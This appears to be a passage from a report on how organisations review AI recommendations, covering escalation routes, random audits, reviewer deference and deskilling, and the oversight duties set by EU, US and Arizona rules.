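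| Emergency, such as possible sepsis | Clinician on duty, using the normal emergency procedure | Act at once and review the case afterwards |

In the third row, a specialist's silence does not count as approval. Under this route, HMRC would have kept paying child benefit until a specialist had looked at each case.

Continuing as before is not always safe, however. If the software warns that a patient's current medicines interact dangerously, leaving them unchanged could do more harm than acting on a false warning. The organisation should decide in advance which mistake would be worse for each type of recommendation, so that a worker on a night shift does not have to decide alone.

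Workers also need to be able to escalate a case when the software recommends nothing. A nurse who is worried about a patient with no alert may be right, since the tool misses ten of the 100 patients who have the condition. When a specialist rejects a recommendation, everyone who received it has to be told in a way they will notice, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

In this invented example, the hospital can follow the route within its 15 hours:

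| Action the alert suggests | Alerts per week | Alerts a specialist reviews | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another question or a cheap test | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| A scan or another costly but reversible step | 125 | 50 | 5 |
| A risky treatment | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Random audit of the 475 cases that nobody escalated | – | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 585 | 150 | 15 |

With a different mix of alerts, the risky treatments alone might need more than 15 hours of specialist review. The hospital would then have to find more specialists, raise the alert threshold or stop using the tool to suggest those treatments. Keeping the rule without enough people to follow it would recreate the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues describe.

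### Random audits

Workers escalate the cases they doubt. If a nurse doesn't notice that a recommendation is wrong, she has no reason to escalate it, so the mistake will not appear in the hospital's records. In a random audit, a specialist reviews some of the cases that nobody escalated.

Suppose that each week specialists prevent 20 wrong decisions among the 110 escalated cases, and nurses make 19 wrong decisions among the other 475, such as dismissing a correct alert. Escalation then catches only about half of the 39 mistakes. The escalation records still show 20 mistakes and 20 corrections, because they cover only escalated cases.

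Auditing 40 of the 475 cases each week would reveal one or two of the missed mistakes on average. After ten weeks, the hospital would have audited 400 cases and found about 16 mistakes. It could then estimate that nurses decide wrongly in 4 per cent of unescalated cases, with a likely range of roughly 2 to 6 per cent. A single week's audit would be too small to show that the error rate is low, because even if it found no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 7 per cent.

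The audit has to use randomly selected cases. If managers choose the cases, they will probably pick ones that already look suspicious, and the confident mistakes will stay hidden. The auditor should also judge each case before seeing what the software recommended and what the nurse did.

Random audits are a poor way to find patients who have the condition but were never flagged by the tool. Only about one in 940 unflagged patients has it, so finding one would take about 94 hours at six minutes per patient. The hospital would do better to start with patients who later receive the diagnosis and check which of them had no alert. This takes far less time, though it will not find patients who are never diagnosed.

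Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from overseeing the whole system over time, which can lead to retraining the AI or redesigning the work. Audits serve both purposes. For example, if most of the mistakes involve patients whose blood results arrived late, the hospital can change when the tool runs, so that each nurse doesn't have to notice the problem separately.

### Delay, deference and wrong corrections

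Review takes time, and delay can do harm. The English mortality alerts took a median of 15 weeks to reach hospitals, which would be too late to help a patient who is getting worse today. Escalating only some cases keeps the queue short, and the escalation route lets staff act before review in an emergency. An organisation should still count the harm caused by waiting when it decides how much review to require, because otherwise more review will always look safer.

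There is also a real risk that specialists will defer to the software, given how often the professional analysts in Anthropic's trial took the option their agent favoured. Hiding the software's recommendation until the specialist has recorded a view should help, though the car-price experiment shows that people may abandon a correct view as soon as they see the advice. To measure the problem, a hospital could give some cases to two specialists and show the recommendation to only one of them. If the one who sees it agrees with the software much more often than the other but is no more accurate, the review is adding little.

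Specialists may also overturn correct advice. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight can introduce its own errors and biases. How much this matters depends on which cases people review. For example, a reviewer might see 100 uncertain recommendations, 60 of them correct, and 100 more reliable ones, 90 of them correct. As in the earlier calculation, the reviewer corrects half of the wrong recommendations and rejects a tenth of the correct ones.

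| Policy | Correct decisions, uncertain cases | Correct decisions, reliable cases | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Review everything | 74 | 86 | 160 |
| Review only the uncertain cases | 74 | 90 | 164 |

Reviewing only the uncertain cases is better than reviewing everything, even if specialist time is free, and reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing. This ranking assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the few mistakes that a reviewer would correct among the reliable cases are the dangerous ones, the hospital should review those cases too.

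A hospital can tell whether its reviewers help only if it records whether each override turned out to be right. Gaube and colleagues consider the most demanding form of oversight to be one in which reviewers must both reject wrong outputs and trust correct ones.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Competence may also decline once people work with automated advice every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published results from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) and had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers examined how the same doctors performed without it.

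The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

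Once the AI was in use, the centres decided at random which examinations would include it, so doctors could not choose easier patients for the examinations without it. But the comparison with the earlier months was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the time of year may have affected the result. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reported that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

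The Hospitalist's figures also suggest that the missing adenomas may have been the less dangerous ones. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before the AI was introduced and 0.28 afterwards. Multiplying each figure by the share of patients with an adenoma gives about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show that patients were unaffected, but they don't suggest that doctors missed serious disease more often.

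However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, calls the research on loss of skill inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors neither lost nor gained skill. Even a firm result from colonoscopy would be weak evidence of how fast a manager or an analyst might lose the habit of asking questions, because spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging whether parking explains missed appointments.

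A reviewer could also lose independence by learning the job from the system she reviews. Some of the statistics tutors enjoyed learning from the AI assistant's conversations. Faas and colleagues point out that this may make reviewing more rewarding, but it also makes the reviewer's judgement depend on the system.

An organisation can guard against both problems by having reviewers do some cases without the software. The audit already provides some, because the auditor judges each case before seeing the recommendation. If auditors' accuracy on these cases falls over several months, that is an early warning. But where the AI clearly helps patients, a hospital may prefer to have reviewers practise on old cases with known outcomes, so that no patient goes without that help.

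## Legal duties to review automated recommendations

An organisation can choose to set up an escalation route, but for some decisions the law requires a person to be involved, or soon will. The five rules compared here differ in who that person must be, and none sets a minimum share of mistakes the reviewer must catch.

| Rule | Who must review | What someone must show | Status in December 2026 |
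|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A trained person with authority, or two people for some biometric matches | That people can oversee the system effectively | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A person, in most cases only if someone affected asks | That the organisation complies with the law | Has applied since 2018 |
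| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on decision support | A health professional, who must be able to check the reasons | Nothing about how well professionals check them | Revised in January 2026 |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director | Who decided, and on what grounds | In effect since July 2026 |
| Joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems | Trained operators | Nothing, though it recommends testing | Advice published in December 2025 |

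### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes review duties only for systems it classes as high-risk, and divides them between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

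The European Commission's *Article 26* would require a hospital, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital would also have to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. The July amendments did not change the rule on overseers, as shown in Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

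The Act therefore requires a trained person but not an independent specialist. A nurse who receives an alert could also oversee the tool, if the hospital trains her and lets her reject its advice. "Support" could include time for checking, but the article sets no minimum amount.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

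Suppose each reviewer confirms 10 per cent of false matches and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent of the false matches, but at least one will reject almost 10 per cent of the correct ones. If the same blurred image misleads both, the second reviewer adds much less protection. The article does not specify whether the second reviewer may know the first reviewer's answer. The rule would not have covered the gun alert at Kenwood High School even in the EU, because that software detects objects and does not identify people.

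### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, public benefits and emergency calls. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

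Some systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. A lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 without the Act requiring anyone to oversee it.

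The postponement was partly due to a lack of technical standards telling providers how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest are still in development, but Legal 500 notes that the new dates will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

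The choice of standard matters because "effectively" could mean very different things. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. One possible checklist item is that the overseer has been told that people tend to trust AI too much. A hospital could tick that item after one training session, but such warnings did little to help the marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study.

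The hospital could test its reviewers on 100 old cases with known outcomes, in which the software was right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Suppose they correct 12 of the wrong recommendations and reject four of the right ones. Accuracy would rise from 80 to 88 per cent. But with only 20 wrong recommendations, the true share that the reviewers would correct could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. A useful test would need more cases and would have to give the reviewers no more time per case than they have at work.

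### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The software doesn't have to be AI, so the article could apply to an EU government that issued debts using the simple division in Robodebt. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

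A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it refused to give details. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

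The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

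The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". A high rate of agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because an employee who checks accurate advice will also agree with it most of the time. It matters more whether the employee had other evidence and could have decided differently. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. By that test, the Colorado child protection teams made the decision themselves, since they could ignore the score and had the family's records to judge by.

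Organisations must be able to show that they comply with the GDPR, but they do not have to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate package from the changes to the AI Act.

### Three sets of rules outside the EU

Whether the FDA regulates decision-support software for health professionals depends partly on whether they can review its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images or signals. Another is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency applies the conditions. Urgent decisions are a particular concern because a clinician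 may have no time to review the recommendation.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this guidance. The 2022 version expected software to offer several options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. This is convenient for doctors but may increase automation bias.

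The FDA's condition concerns what the software makes available to the professional. It doesn't require the professional to read that information, or the vendor to show that people who read it notice mistakes.

Arizona sets the highest requirement for the reviewer's qualifications. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the health software company CureIS, describes the state's HB 2175. The law requires a medical director to review each case individually and exercise independent medical judgement before a health plan refuses a claim or a request for approval as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

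This rule comes closest to specialist review as defined here. The director must be independent of the recommendation but may work for the insurer, which saves money on each refusal. The rule applies only to refusals, so software can approve claims without a doctor. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep patients from losing care, but it will not catch approvals of unnecessary treatment.

A shortage of reviewers could undermine this rule too. If software recommends 300 refusals a day, a single director working eight hours has 96 seconds per case. Knight says the insurer must be able to show who decided, what information was available and why the outcome followed. Such a record can show that a decision was made without the patient's notes, but not how many wrong refusals the directors approved.

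The main document for power stations, water treatment and other industrial systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, the UK and several other countries. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, train staff to maintain their manual skills, test AI before connecting it to live equipment and have a way of running safely without it. The last of these protects the public even if nobody notices a bad recommendation. The document is advisory, so ignoring it does not by itself break the law.

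### The clinic under all five rules

Whether a rule applies depends mainly on what the software's result is used for. Most of what the clinic manager receives falls outside all of the rules.

| Recommendation | Rules that could apply |
|---|---|
| Start a shuttle because of the construction | None |
| Put fewer nurses on Monday's rota because the software expects fewer patients | None |
| Phone patients who are likely to miss appointments | None |
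| Close on Fridays because attendance is low | None |
| Remove a patient from the clinic's list because of a high no-show score | GDPR Article 22 if the software decides or staff draw strongly on the score; possibly the AI Act from December 2027 |
| Start treatment because an alert says the patient may have a disease | FDA conditions in the US; the AI Act from August 2028 if the tool is a high-risk medical device |
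| Refuse to pay for a patient's scan (the insurer's decision) | Arizona's HB 2175 if the reason is medical necessity; possibly GDPR Article 22 in the EU |

The shuttle is exempt because it is not a decision about an individual. American law also excludes administrative support software, such as software for appointment schedules, from the definition of a medical device. These exemptions are sensible for a shuttle, which the clinic can cancel after a month, but less reassuring for the Friday closure. Closing could make care harder to reach for hundreds of patients who can't come on other days, yet only removing an individual patient from the list might trigger a duty to involve a human.

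The boundaries of the AI Act are not fully settled. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and the Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples. Software that finds people who need preventive care is outside the category for public benefits and services, as long as nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude patients. Software that suggests invitations to breast screening and also checks who is eligible is high-risk. A clinic could bring its existing software into the category by starting to use its outreach list to decide whom to see first.

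The examples also leave out software that checks claims on private health insurance, because the relevant category covers only risk assessment and pricing. In Arizona, a medical director would have to review an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan, but in the EU the software used in that decision would not be high-risk under this category. Software that assesses claims for public sickness benefits is high-risk, even if it only flags suspicious ones for a caseworker.

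Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because under the draft guidelines the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Freshfields. A reviewer may still help a provider argue that the software does only limited or preparatory work. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts some such systems in the Annex III areas, but never those that profile individuals. A no-show score is a profile, but this matters only if the clinic uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III.

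Whether a medical device counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends partly on its class. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The Commission will also be able to waive some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already imposes the same ones.

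### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules like these assume that a person can reduce the risk of a flawed tool. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Many of them let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person stays involved. But research suggests that people often cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Most of the risk then remains, while the agency and the vendor can point to the human oversight to present the tool as safe, and blame the person when it fails. Green concludes that such policies can legitimise tools that governments should not be using.

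Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In Robodebt, the department would first have had to explain how a yearly total could show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so caseworkers would not have needed to notice the problem one debt at a time.

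The experiments with reviewers largely support Green's claim that people often cannot do what the policies require. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it requires knowing which tools agencies would have dropped if they could not point to a human reviewer. If agencies would have used the tools anyway, removing the reviewer would only take away a weak safeguard. If legislatures accept bad tools because they are promised a reviewer, the rule does harm.

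One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns a lone reviewer judging one output at a time. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and is sometimes beyond what people can do, but they propose several layers of it, in which a radiologist corrects one report, a developer watches for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order changes to the system. Johann Laux, one of their co-authors, similarly argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2024) that institutions should treat human overseers as fallible and design checks on them too. Both proposals allow for much of what Green says about individuals and move some way towards the institutional oversight he wants.

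A human reviewer can also correct errors that claimants report. Someone who has lost a benefit can tell a caseworker about a return flight that the records missed, and the caseworker can restore the payment. Even a reviewer who rarely spots mistakes unaided may do this well. However, this helps only people who complain, and their payments have usually stopped by then.

Evidence is also expensive to gather. Even the Kenyan trial was too small to measure treatment failures reliably, and few agencies could run a larger one. If agencies had to prove better outcomes before using a tool, they would lose some useful ones. Decisions made without a tool rarely face any such test, though they can also be unfair, as those made without the score in Colorado may have been.

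Green's demand for evidence about the oversight itself is much easier to meet. Testing the oversight on old cases with known errors takes a few days, and the Colorado county went further by running a randomised trial of its tool and staff together. Agencies could match the evidence to the stakes, using a short test for a tool that lists patients to phone and a trial for one that informs decisions about children's safety. The AI Act could move towards meeting Green's demand if its standards require experiments, but most of the criticism would still apply if they require only a checklist.

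### Who answers for a mistake

Organisations have not settled who is responsible when a review fails. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a 2026 Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders.

| Who should answer for a serious AI error | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the tool | A quarter |
| That employee's manager | A quarter |
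| The company's risk team | A quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Unsure | 10% |

Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, because the right answer depends on the error. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, described a case at a large American retailer in which an employee used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, but a manager could have required approval before the first message went out, and a risk team could have limited how many the software sent per hour. None of the five rules would have required anyone to review those messages.

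The EU rules place their duties on organisations. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible if a system is designed so that people cannot oversee it, and the deployer is responsible if it assigns oversight to someone without training or authority. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how to use the data is responsible, and under the SCHUFA judgment this can be the company that produced the score. Arizona's law is unusual in requiring a particular officer to make the decision. A hospital may still discipline a nurse who follows bad advice, whatever its own legal duties.

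Vendors may face more claims under a revised EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People can claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a clinic that wasted money on a shuttle.

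When no rule covers a recommendation, the clinic has to assign responsibility itself. If the operations manager had received the builders' notice that the patients' car park was open, it would be fair to hold her responsible for ignoring it. But she could not see the number of bookings, and whoever decided to send her the findings without the figures or an analyst to ask is responsible for that.
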